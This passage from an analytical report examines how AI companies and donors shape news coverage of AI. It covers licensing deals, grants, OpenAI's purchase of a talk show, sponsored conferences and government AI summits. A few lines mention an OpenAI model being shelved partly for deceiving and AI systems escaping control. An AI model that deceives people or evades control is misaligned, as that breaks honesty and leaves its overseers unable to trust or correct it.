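| Dotdash Meredith (Investopedia) | OpenAI | May 2024 | At least $16 million a year | *The Economics of AI Training Data* |
| Axios | OpenAI | January 2025 | Three years, with money for four local newsrooms | Digiday |
| *New York Times* | Amazon | May 2025 | $20–25 million a year | Columbia Journalism Review |

More deals followed in November 2026. OpenAI announced on the 18th that ChatGPT would show summaries and excerpts from *Le Figaro*. Davies (2026) reported a multi-year agreement on the 30th in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*. Apple has offered partnerships to more than 20 news organisations, according to Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers*.

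News Corp's two licences could bring in about $100 million a year. That is little more than 1 per cent of the company's revenue of over $8 billion, but most of it is profit because the articles already exist. Any pressure to please the buyer is probably strongest shortly before renewal, which for Axios would be in January 2028.

Lawsuits give publishers the opposite motive, because one seeking damages has a financial interest in readers believing the defendant stole its work. Press Gazette counts around a dozen claims against OpenAI since the end of 2023, led by the *New York Times*, and about six against Perplexity, including one that CNN filed in May 2026.

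Many publishers license their articles to one AI company while suing another. News Corp has a licensing deal with OpenAI and is suing Perplexity, while the *New York Times* is suing OpenAI and has a licensing deal with Amazon. Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025) gives further examples and ends by disclosing Axios' own agreement with OpenAI. If these payments affect coverage, they should lead to kinder treatment of particular companies. Because publishers have such mixed interests, there is little reason to expect those being paid to go easy on AI in general.

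Publishers share an interest in the rules for licensing their work to AI companies. In October 2026, the *New York Times* joined SPUR, a coalition that wants common standards for AI licences (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). When its journalists cover whether AI companies need permission to train on copyrighted work, they are covering an issue that affects their employer's income. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, most publishers can't afford a formal deal or a lawsuit, so these conflicts of interest are concentrated at large outlets.

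### Tools, grants and a talk show

Advertising is the hardest tie to measure, because publishers don't usually reveal how much each advertiser spends. Gifts of money and software are more visible. Nieman Lab (2024) reported that in October 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft each promised $2.5 million in cash and $2.5 million in computing credits to a programme that pays for AI specialists at American city newspapers and broadcasters. In July 2026 OpenAI committed another $5 million and $3 million in credits over two years to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news. Tom Rubin, who oversees OpenAI's content deals, described such partnerships in Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) as "consistent with our mission". That September, OpenAI (2026) added tools and training for two American journalism schools.

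Reporters who use these tools every day may write about them more knowledgeably, but may also find it harder to imagine working without them. That matters if Magalhães is right that newspapers already treat AI as inevitable.

OpenAI went further on 2 April 2026 and bought a media company, TBPN, a daily live talk show about technology and business that is popular with founders and investors. Altman posted that he didn't expect the hosts "to go any easier on us", according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026), and OpenAI promised them editorial independence. But the show now reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, as The Next Web's *OpenAI buys TBPN, Silicon Valley’s favourite tech talk show* (2026) noted, and OpenAI planned to wind down the show's conventional advertising. TBPN will then depend on a single owner, whereas a show with thirty advertisers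 can risk annoying one of them. Because Lehane's job is to win over governments and the public, the hosts may face pressure to protect OpenAI's image, and a promise of independence is weak protection against that.

According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the conflict of interest was real, but it mattered more that OpenAI was now "closer to where opinions are formed". Consistent with this reading, OpenAI (2026) subtitled its announcement "Accelerating the global conversation around AI" and praised the TBPN team's ability to "convene influential voices".

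### Donors who worry about AI

People worried about AI also fund journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit founded in 2022, places early-career reporters in established newsrooms and covers their pay. In *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, published by the news site Semafor, Tani (2025) reported that Bloomberg, *Time*, the Verge and the *Los Angeles Times* had taken Tarbell fellows. Tarbell's funders include the Future of Life Institute, which warns about AI risks, and Coefficient Giving, a foundation with ties to Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* also reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Tarbell between $100,000 and $1 million.

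The arrangement drew attention in late 2025, after a fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofit groups that criticised it. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the reporting, not about its accuracy. The Future of Life Institute was both one of the groups in the story and one of Tarbell's funders, and NBC quietly added a disclosure.

Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, told Tani that a "strict firewall" separates donors from stories and that Tarbell never directs coverage. Fellows answer to editors in their host newsrooms, and some of their articles have been positive about AI or critical of Anthropic. Tani still thought editors should hesitate to accept journalists paid by an organisation with a point of view.

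A firewall can protect individual stories, but donors still choose to pay for more reporting on AI rather than on courts or schools. According to the Washington Examiner, NBC took on its Tarbell fellow a month before it announced major layoffs in October 2025. Donors can therefore influence how much a newsroom writes about AI without changing what any story says, which is agenda-setting rather than framing. OpenAI's grants influence newsrooms too, but the specialists at the city newspapers mainly help their colleagues adopt AI, while Tarbell's fellows write the news about it. Disclosure is therefore more important in Tarbell's case, and it should come before a company complains.

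### Whether a deal has changed coverage

No published study seems to have compared an outlet's AI coverage before and after one of these deals. The available evidence comes from research and reporting done for other reasons. In Shen's count, the share of *Wall Street Journal* articles that combined AI terms with words for risk was highest in 2025, the year after News Corp signed with OpenAI. In September 2026 the *Journal* published Zeff's report that OpenAI had dropped a model partly because it was deceptive. The licence didn't stop the newspaper from embarrassing OpenAI, which pays News Corp, the paper's owner. It could still have had a subtler effect, such as a gentler headline or a story that no editor assigned.

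A proper test would need a comparison company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 per cent of a newspaper's stories about OpenAI are mainly critical in the year before it signs a licence, and 44 per cent in the year after. Coverage seems to have become harsher despite the money. But if the critical share of its stories about Anthropic, which pays it nothing, rose from 40 to 50 per cent over the same two years, OpenAI's treatment was 6 points milder than expected:

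(44 − 40) − (50 − 40) = −6

Statisticians call this a difference in differences. It works only if the two companies would otherwise have attracted the same change in criticism, and a scandal at Anthropic could produce the same −6 without any favouritism. With 200 articles in each of the four groups, the margin of error would be about 14 points, and reducing it to 6 would take more than 1,000 in each. To get that many, researchers would probably have to pool articles from several publishers that signed deals in different years, which would also keep one company's bad month from determining the result.

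### Three publisher-run conferences

Business publishers also run conferences, at which their journalists interview executives and officials on stage. The publisher creates its own news peg this way, since it organises the event, asks the questions and writes the articles. (Government summits work differently, because officials set the agenda and reporters come as guests.)

Axios held its AI+DC Summit in Washington on 25 March 2026. Its seven sponsors included Anthropic, Adobe, UnitedHealth Group and the advocacy group Build American AI. People could register to attend or join a waiting list, and anyone could watch online. Axios named seven of its staff on the invitation, including three technology correspondents, but did not say who chose the speakers.

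*Fortune* scheduled its Brainstorm AI conference for 7 and 8 December 2026 in San Francisco. Fortune's *Brainstorm AI 2026* page says attendance is by invitation only and costs $3,500. The sponsors are the consulting firm Accenture, Reuters' parent company Thomson Reuters, and IDA Ireland, an Irish government agency that attracts foreign investment. None of them trains frontier models, but Accenture and Thomson Reuters sell AI services to the kind of executive who attends. Editorial staff run the programme, at least in name. For the 2025 event, Fortune (2025) listed Brainstorm's editorial director, Andrew Nusca, and three co-chairs, including Jeremy Kahn, the magazine's AI editor.

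The Information, a subscription technology news site, held AI Agenda Live in San Francisco on 23 September 2026, two weeks after Coxon's resignation. The site's reporters hosted the event, and the site promised an "intentionally intimate" day with few attendees per speaker.

### Who spoke in Washington

The count below combines Axios' invitation with the later programme on its livestream page, which added one name, Franck Cordes (Axios, 2026). It excludes the Axios journalists who asked the questions and the two smaller events held earlier that week.

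| Affiliation | Newsroom programme | Sponsors' segments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Joe Dominguez (Constellation), Bryan Heisey (Cortina Productions), Craig Martell (Lockheed Martin), Amjad Masad (Replit), Dina Powell McCormick (Meta), Hartley Thompson (Microblink) | Ron Ash (Accenture Federal Services), Sandeep Dadlani (UnitedHealth Group), Sarah Heck (Anthropic), Louise Pentland (Adobe) | 10 |
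| Government | Kat Cammack (House of Representatives), Josh Hawley (Senate), Michael Kratsios (White House), Mark Warner (Senate) | None | 4 |
| Civil society | Franck Cordes and Patrick Madden (National Archives Foundation) | None | 2 |
| Academic | None | None | 0 |

Companies supplied 10 of the 16 speakers, or 63 per cent, compared with roughly a third of the voices in news articles. Sponsorship accounts for much of the gap, since without the four sponsors' representatives, companies supplied 6 of 12. Axios marked three of those twelve (Heisey, Madden and Thompson) as giving demonstrations. The other nine were four company executives, four officials and Cordes, so the interviews the newsroom arranged were split almost evenly between industry and government.

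The table makes civil society look better represented than it was, because it counts the National Archives Foundation, which does not work on AI risk. Nobody on the list came from a university, a trade union, a consumer group or an AI safety organisation.

The mix of speakers varies between events, so one event can't represent them all. The Information's *AI Agenda Live SF 2026* page names 17 speakers, all from companies. Axios invited both OpenAI's chief financial officer and Nate Soares, co-author of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, to its San Francisco summit on 3 December 2026. *Fortune*'s list of past Brainstorm participants includes academics such as Fei-Fei Li and Dawn Song.

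### Opportunities and guardrails on stage

Axios (2026) published five takeaways from the Washington summit. Two were about opportunities, and both came from executives. Powell McCormick said that building AI infrastructure would require 500,000 electricians within two years, and Masad said that AI lets people without training build software. The other three came from officials. Warner was ready to bet that unemployment among recent graduates would rise from 9 per cent to at least 30 per cent before 2028. Hawley hoped that two verdicts against Meta and YouTube over teenagers' mental health would push Congress to regulate social media, and Kratsios promoted the White House's plan for AI legislation.

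Three of the four sponsors' segments were about what AI can do for health care, government and creative work. In the fourth, Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, said that over 70 per cent of Americans want the government to have a role in AI's future.

This division of labour explains why Axios (2026) led its newsletter the next morning with the headline "AI optimism collides with public fear". It also shows how much the discussion of guardrails depended on politicians attending. None of the five takeaways concerned AI systems that deceive people or escape control, although the summit's sponsors included a company that studies both.

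Guardrails can be almost absent from a conference agenda when no officials take part. The Information advertised six topics for AI Agenda Live: upcoming models, new model designs, disruption in white-collar industries, reliable agents, AI hardware, and business products that are selling. Only disruption suggests a harm, and listeners could equally take it as a tip about where to invest.

*Fortune* promised to "interrogate" ethical and geopolitical issues at Brainstorm AI, but the first problems its introduction raised were data centres that "we can't build fast enough" and companies that have yet to adopt AI fully. In Entman's terms, this defines the problem as delay and implies more building as the remedy, a definition many residents of Harwood would not have shared.

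### From the stage to the headline

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates spoke at Axios' San Francisco summit on the afternoon of 3 December. *Bill Gates warns major cyberattacks could become a weekly reality* (Bragg, 2026) was online at 6.04 that evening, nearly an hour before the event was due to end. Readers who found the story through a search engine would have seen that title, which presents weekly attacks as a possibility. The headline above the article itself was closer to a forecast: "Exclusive: Bill Gates warns of years of weekly cyberattacks". The word "exclusive" referred to Axios having booked Gates as a speaker, not to anything a reporter had uncovered.

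*Fortune* does the same on a larger scale, and states on its *Conferences* page that its journalists cover the sessions. Three days after its 2025 Brainstorm AI conference opened, it ran *What OpenAI's 'code red' will accomplish*, by Nusca, with a photograph of OpenAI's chief operating officer on the Brainstorm stage. Kahn's newsletter *Highlights from Fortune Brainstorm AI San Francisco* (2025) covered the same event. In June 2026, after Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, appeared at a sister conference, *Fortune* reported that he hadn't "written a line of code by hand" in eight months, which was interesting news and also excellent publicity for Anthropic.

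Other conference headlines present caution as the problem. On its events page, Axios links to two articles from its New York summit, "Startups fear new AI rules will entrench big tech and crush small competitors" and "AI hesitancy keeps cybersecurity leaders up at night". The first headline presents rules as a threat and the second presents reluctance to use AI as one, though both may fairly report what people said on stage.

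### What sponsors get

Critics object that sponsors are buying a favourable setting. Four of the seven sponsors in Washington did get speaking slots. Axios listed their representatives on its invitation under "View from the Top", a title that doesn't indicate payment. Its write-up was clearer and put their remarks in a separate section headed "Content from the sponsors' segments".

Publishers can reply that editorial staff work separately from the sales department. The Washington event partly supports this, since journalists ran the interviews and Axios left the sponsors' speakers out of the programme on its livestream page. Mills, who was on the team for Axios' San Francisco summit, had written about the extraordinary length of Anthropic's risk disclosures in October, seven months after Anthropic sponsored the Washington event. However, the separation cannot be complete, because Axios sells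 sponsors closeness to its newsroom, telling them that its events "bring our Smart Brevity journalism to life", a reference to its house style.

Another argument for stage interviews is that they put executives on record, in front of witnesses, without a press officer to tidy up the answers. The value of this depends on the questions. When the latest verdict against Meta came up in Washington, Powell McCormick answered that the company was working hard to "ensure that there's not harmful content", which was on the record but uninformative. *Fortune*'s editor-in-chief asked Ruth Porat, Alphabet's chief investment officer, a harder question about a forecast that the AI boom would end in "massive U.S. capital destruction", but it was an investor's question about whether the spending will pay off.

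A comparison from September suggests that conferences tend to miss details about AI risk that reporting can uncover. The speakers listed for AI Agenda Live on September 23 included Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of core products. Five days later, the *Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and described how the model had misbehaved. OpenAI may not have made the decision by the time of the conference, and an executive could hardly have announced it there anyway. Still, readers learned the most about a dangerous model from a reporter who had a specific story to confirm.

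There is therefore a strong case that sponsors buy a platform, but it is unproven that they also buy soft questions. Someone could test this by comparing the questions that the same journalist asks sponsors and other guests. A large part of the slant probably comes from the audience. Executives attend to learn how to use AI and what competitors are doing, so a publisher that serves them would invite many of the same speakers even without sponsors.

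### Effects on the audience and the public

Axios tells sponsors that 66 per cent of its event audience are directors or more senior, and that 15 per cent are top executives. These people decide which AI systems their companies buy and what safeguards to demand, so changing a few of their minds could matter more than shifting national opinion by a percentage point. But the audience figures don't show what attendees learn. Somebody who pays $3,500 for a conference called "AI Eats the World" has probably already decided to adopt AI, and may learn about products without learning more about the risks. To find out, a publisher would have to survey attendees on facts and opinions before and after the event, and compare them with similar people who didn't attend.

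Anyone can watch the livestreams for free, but people who set aside an afternoon for a business summit are unlikely to be typical of the public. Most people will encounter these events through an article. Palazzolo wrote *What I Learned From AI Agenda Live* for The Information's subscribers, while Gates's warning was free to read and came from a famous person. The survey experiments suggest that one such article would shift the average reader's opinion only slightly. They don't show what happens when a reader sees Gates's forecast without the question that prompted it, or without the names of the companies that sponsored the event.

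## How government summits and expert statements reach the public

When a government holds an AI summit, its ministers choose the theme, guests and programme, as Axios and *Fortune* do for their conferences. Ministers can also invite presidents, whom newsrooms will cover whatever the agenda. Governments have held four such summits since 2023, at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Researchers and campaigners have reached the same newsrooms with fewer resources by publishing short statements signed by well-known people. Two of these statements came out in March and May 2023, shortly before Britain announced the first summit.

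### Bletchley Park chooses its subject

The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published before the event, limited discussion to two risks from the most advanced models: misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of human control. The government left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to national governments and other bodies, such as the OECD. It capped the event at around 100 participants. Everyone else could contribute through earlier workshops, watch the speeches online, or put questions to the organisers on X and LinkedIn.

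A small meeting on a narrow subject is more likely to reach agreement. But the same document defined AI safety as preventing harm of any kind, including psychological and economic harm to individuals. Anyone who read that governments had agreed on "AI safety" could easily have thought the agreement covered more than it did.

The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) names 46 academic and civil-society bodies, 40 industry bodies, seven multilateral organisations and 27 governments besides Britain's. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reported on the list, pointing out that half the industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States while Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was presenting Britain as the "geographical home" of AI safety.

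Campaigners complained that the organisers had shut out civil society. The list of participants includes the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, two prominent critics of the focus on extinction, but no trade union or consumer group. The complaint is therefore more accurate if civil society means organisations with large memberships. The digital rights group Connected by Data worked with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group on an open letter of protest, which more than 100 people and organisations signed. According to Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023), the *Financial Times* covered the letter first and its arguments then appeared throughout the summit coverage. By leaving these groups out, the government had given reporters a conflict to write about, and the groups may have got more attention than they would have by attending a closed session.

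British officials had been talking to other governments and to frontier developers since early September. On the first day of the summit, the European Union and all 28 governments present, including those of the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The UK government stressed to Parliament that the signatories represented most of the world's population and economy.

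### From safety to investment

Six months later, South Korea and Britain held a smaller summit in Seoul, partly online. *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the hosts added "innovation" and "inclusivity" to the agenda. The participants' list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) has 18 industry bodies and nine from academia and civil society, whereas industry had been slightly outnumbered at Bletchley. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, moved from the academic and civil-society group at Bletchley to the industry group in Seoul.

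The main results still concerned safety. Large developers promised to write and follow frameworks for keeping their models' risks tolerable, and ministers from 27 countries agreed to work out when a model's abilities would pose "severe risks", as the UK government announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

China's position in Seoul is easy to misreport. China could have joined the ministers' agreement on severe risks but didn't. The Seoul Declaration was the leaders' document, and according to CSIS, the hosts had invited China only to the ministers' meeting. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, nevertheless describes China as having refrained from signing the Declaration. Zhipu AI, a Chinese start-up, did sign the companies' commitments.

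The February 2025 summit in Paris differed from earlier ones in scale and message. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, and that President Emmanuel Macron, who wanted to convey optimism and attract investors, announced €109 billion in investment. Companies that had promised safety frameworks in Seoul used the summit to show off new products, although many had written the frameworks. Specialists continued to discuss loss of control over AI at side events. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity".

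The New Delhi summit in February 2026 was closer to an exposition, with hundreds of thousands of attendees and sessions for civil-society groups on the main programme. *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026), an analysis by a digital rights lawyer, found that government bodies were involved in about 40 per cent of the 793 public events, and companies and industry associations in another 35 per cent. That leaves roughly 200 events for everyone else, more than the entire Bletchley summit could have held. Chief executives had their own round table, but civil society did not. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) add in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that the organisers did not admit civil society on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke, when heads of state and senior executives were in the room. They call this a "participation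 paradox", in which campaigners receive more invitations to speak but still have little say over the agenda.

| Summit | Emphasis | Attendance | Access for civil society | Who endorsed the main text | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Misuse and loss of control | About 100 people, 28 governments | 46 academic and civil-society bodies, no unions | 28 countries and the EU | No government present |
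| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Smaller, partly online | Nine academic and civil-society bodies | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 and the EU | China (ministers' text) |
| Paris, February 2025 | Adoption, investment, public benefit | Over 1,000 people, more than 100 countries | Working groups and side events, restricted entry to the main summit | 61 countries and blocs | United States, Britain |
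| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access to AI, development, economic impact | Hundreds of thousands of people, more than 100 countries | Official sessions, but no entry on the day of Modi's speech | 86 countries and two organisations at first | Neither the United States nor China held out |

The growing number of signatures is a poor measure of how much governments agreed to do. In New Delhi, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejected centralised oversight of AI, but the United States still endorsed the declaration, which was easy to do because the text was not binding.

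### What was left by the time it reached the news

Governments and companies save announcements for summits because they know reporters will be there. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls summits a "hook" for such announcements and gives the example of President Biden's executive order on AI, which the White House issued just before the Bletchley summit. The order drew enough attention that some journalists wrote that the Americans had "upstaged" their hosts, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* (2023).

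Coverage of the Paris summit focused on who had refused to sign. Reuters opened its report by saying that the United States and Britain had not signed, and The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) mentioned both the agreement and the American refusal in its headline. Few readers will have learned that the signatories also planned observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. A headline about two refusals also doesn't show that the reasons had little in common. The British government told the *Financial Times* that the text was too vague on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, while American officials reportedly disliked its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

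News outlets summarized the New Delhi AI summit in at least three defensible ways. India's public broadcaster described the summit's declaration as a "broad-based global consensus" in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah stressed the lack of binding steps in *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). *Fortune*'s headline referred to "a $200 billion boost".

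Business readers would remember the investment figure. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an Indian minister expected over $200 billion of investment within two years. The two largest pledges were $110 billion over seven years from Reliance and $100 billion by 2035 from Adani. Together they exceed $200 billion, but spread evenly they would provide only a little over $50 billion in the first two years. Either the minister was counting a great deal of other investment, or someone mixed up the timescales.

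Nolan's article covers risk much better than its headline does. It reports that companies in New Delhi promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test them in more languages. Both steps are useful, but neither would stop a model from deceiving its users. The article also quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, who complained that the official outcome left out many dangers that delegates had discussed in private "with greater urgency than ever", including loss of control and threats to children.

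It is harder to establish whether coverage as a whole followed the hosts from safety to investment. The newsletter of DeepLearning.AI, an education company, covered two of the summits, which allows a small comparison. Its headlines were *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* in 2024 and *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* in 2026, and the second article welcomed a turn away from "theoretical hazards". That wording is consistent with the views of the company's founder, Andrew Ng, who has long been sceptical of fears about extinction. Marsh wrote in *AI Safety Summit* that reporters covering Bletchley, in Britain and abroad, largely repeated the host's emphasis on frontier risks, and that even critical articles tended to present the technology as unstoppable. Marsh works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and gave no figures.

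No published study seems to have coded coverage of all four summits with the same categories. The closest is an analysis by the research group Root Cause of 1,000 British and European articles and 30,000 YouTube videos from May 2023, six months before the Bletchley summit. According to Luminate's *Addressing AI Safety immediately* (2023), the analysis found that journalists quoted companies far more than anyone else, and that no civil-society voice was among the 20 most quoted people and organisations. Luminate funds campaigns against large technology companies and included the finding in a briefing for reporters, with a list of questions to ask. Still, the finding shows that companies dominated the quotations before the British government had drawn up a guest list, so the summit can't have caused it.

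There is also some evidence that the business press did not follow the hosts' change of theme. Shen's measure of risk coverage in the *Wall Street Journal* peaked in 2025, the year of the Paris summit.

### Three statements

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That May the Center for AI Safety published a single 22-word sentence stating that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a 30-word call to prohibit superintelligence.

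| Statement | Request | Names that attracted reporters | What the text left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months | Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Yoshua Bengio | How anyone would check that developers had stopped |
| May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | How likely extinction is, how it would happen, what to do |
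| October 2025 | No superintelligence without scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Meghan, Steve Bannon | Who would enforce the ban, and who would decide that scientists agreed |

Short statements are easier to report accurately and easier to sign. A reporter can print a 22-word statement in full, with little risk of error, and every extra sentence gives somebody a reason not to sign. Hinton and Sam Altman could both endorse the May 2023 statement because it did not mention regulation, on which they might have disagreed. In Entman's terms, the statement defines a problem and judges its importance but names no cause and recommends no remedy, so readers learned that eminent people were worried but had to look elsewhere for the reason.

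The pause letter was longer, and coverage left out more of it. Besides a pause, the letter asked for new regulators, audits, liability for harm caused by AI, and ways of marking machine-made text and images. It raised propaganda and lost jobs alongside loss of control. The call for a pause overshadowed most of this. Two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, later asked early signatories why they had signed, and found that relatively few were mainly afraid of extinction. Many were more troubled by how fast companies were racing each other. Someone who read only the headlines would have seen the letter as a much more uniform expression of fear.

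Famous signatories get a statement covered outside the technology pages. A celebrity magazine is unlikely to write about Bengio but can write about the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Bannon's name beside theirs was itself news. The drawback is that coverage then focuses on the names. After the extinction statement, reporters concentrated on the technology executives who had signed it, and other newspapers soon questioned whether those executives wanted publicity or a hand in writing the rules. That is a fair question about Altman but not about most of the professors on the list, who had nothing to sell, and the answer has no bearing on whether the statement is true. The question was much less relevant by October 2025, because the three chief executives had not signed the call for a ban.

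### Opinion before and after

Polling allows a few comparisons, though none was designed to measure the effect of summits or expert statements. In YouGov's 2023 polls, 46 per cent of respondents were concerned about extinction in April, soon after the pause letter, and 43 per cent on 20 November, 18 days after the Bletchley summit closed. The extinction statement and the summit both came between the two polls, so any large and lasting rise in worry they caused should be visible. The sampling error on the difference is about 2.3 points, or perhaps 3 after allowing for weighting, so any real rise is unlikely.

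This is weaker evidence than it looks. Worry could have jumped in June and subsided by the autumn without either poll detecting it. The pause letter may already have raised the April figure, and there is no earlier figure to compare it with because YouGov had not asked the question before. The respondents were also Americans, so their answers may not reflect how the summit affected opinion in Britain, where it was held.

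The Paris summit fell between another pair of YouGov polls. Concern was at 36 per cent around the start of December 2024 and 37 per cent in March 2025. With about 1,100 people in each sample, the true change could have been five or six points in either direction, so these polls could not have shown whether Macron's optimism reassured any Americans.

Quinnipiac's polls are much too far apart to isolate the effect of the New Delhi summit. They recorded an 11-point rise in pessimism between April 2025 and March 2026, a month after the summit, and that period also included the superintelligence statement and a great deal of news about jobs. The summit's cheerful message did not prevent the rise, but there's no reason to suppose that many respondents had heard it.

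Organisers of statements also produce polls. The Future of Life Institute released its call for a ban with a survey of 2,000 American adults, 64 per cent of whom thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proved safe, or should never build it. The interviews took place before the statement appeared, so the survey cannot measure the statement's effect on opinion, but it let reporters write that the public agreed with the signatories.

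A proper test would be fairly easy to run, since governments announce summits months ahead. A pollster could interview the same people the week before and the week after, ask whether they had heard of the event, and repeat this in a country where the summit got little coverage. The sample would have to be large, because an effect as small as those in the survey experiments, limited to the minority who follow a summit, would be too small to detect in a poll of 1,000.

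### Whether catastrophe draws institutions away from present harms

Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that headlines about extinction make readers care less about present harms. Critics of the Bletchley summit were mostly concerned with governments instead. They argued that ministers and officials have limited time, and that focusing on hypothetical systems leaves less of it for biased welfare software or election disinformation. *After the Summit* (2023) quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that was invited to attend, as saying that many people in industry, academia and civil society had rejected the summit's focus as too narrow.

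Two pieces of evidence support them. Britain's own planning document took discrimination and misinformation off the agenda. And Luminate pointed out that while ministers were preparing to discuss loss of control, the same government was pushing a bill through Parliament that would weaken data protection law, one of the few existing laws that restrain AI companies. The timing is awkward for the government, but it doesn't show that the bill and the summit were connected, because a government that wanted lighter data rules would probably have proposed them without a summit.

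Marsh also made an argument about power, noting that technology companies spent €113 million lobbying the European Union in a year, while one of the main funds for European civil-society work on AI had about €2 million to give away. Those figures are a good reason to worry about corporate influence, but they don't show that talk of catastrophe is its source, since companies lobby about taxes and privacy in the same way.

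The fullest reply comes from Swoboda and colleagues, who asked whether each supposed effect of existential-risk talk exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about existential risk. Executives dominate AI policy debates, but they have also dominated those on tobacco and energy, where they usually played dangers down. Policymakers continued to address present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk, and Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence that searches for AI ethics and funding for organisations in that field had held steady or grown.

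Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised two of the three statements. Readers can still check the paper's examples, and the one about Newsom counts against the claim that legislators are preoccupied with catastrophe. The argument is weakest where it relies on attention to present harms having "grown". Attention could have risen by a tenth in a year when it would have risen by a third without competition from extinction risk, and search trends can't show whether that happened. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, a regulator worried about bias might require companies to clean their training data, which a regulator worried about extinction might consider a waste of effort.

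Some defenders of the Bletchley summit compare it to climate summits, which concentrate on global warming and leave habitat loss to other forums. This defense works only if other forums address what Bletchley left out. It also assumes that present harms from AI are mainly domestic, although disinformation crosses borders at least as easily as a dangerous model does.

News coverage offers little support for the critics' view. In one of the regional samples in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, societal risks accounted for 50.9 per cent of the coverage and existential risks for 6.7 per cent. A minister who relied on such coverage to judge priorities would not have focused mainly on extinction, although the figures don't measure what governments themselves prioritised.

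The later summits are a rough test of the argument that concern about catastrophe crowds out present harms, and they don't support it. If the argument were right, present harms should have received more attention once Paris and New Delhi moved on from catastrophe. Gupta found that the New Delhi agenda was full of "innovation", "growth" and "scale", while "discrimination", "surveillance" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of the high-level sessions. In *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026), Amnesty International judged that the gap between state protection of people's rights and an increasingly unchecked industry was widening with each summit. The Future of Life Institute, which worries about catastrophe, was just as disappointed. Investment seems to have displaced both subjects. The test is rough because the American government changed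 a few weeks before Paris, and an administration hostile to regulation might have pushed both subjects aside whichever country was hosting.

### Agreement by invitation

All the governments at Bletchley signed its declaration, partly because of whom Britain had invited and how mild the wording was. France included more than 100 countries in its summit, and 61 countries and blocs signed, but two major allies refused. Nothing suggests that the world had become correspondingly more divided about AI. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) discusses a club of the most advanced AI nations, which would decide whom else to admit. Such a group could probably agree faster and on more, but outsiders would learn less from its agreement about what everyone else thinks.

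An expert statement doesn't show how many experts disagree with it, because nobody can sign against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 20,000 AI researchers and 1,000 sign a warning. The other 19,000 may disagree, dislike the wording, or never have seen it, and the list would look the same whether a tenth of them shared the worry or nine-tenths did. A longer list doesn't resolve this, because organisers can ask more people who are likely to say yes. The names can also be wrong. An early version of the pause letter listed Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had not signed it and did not agree with it.

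LeCun and Hinton shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio, yet their assessments of the danger are so far apart that, according to Swoboda and colleagues, at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. A reporter who covers only the statement leaves out this disagreement. But quoting one person from each side makes the field look evenly split when it may not be.

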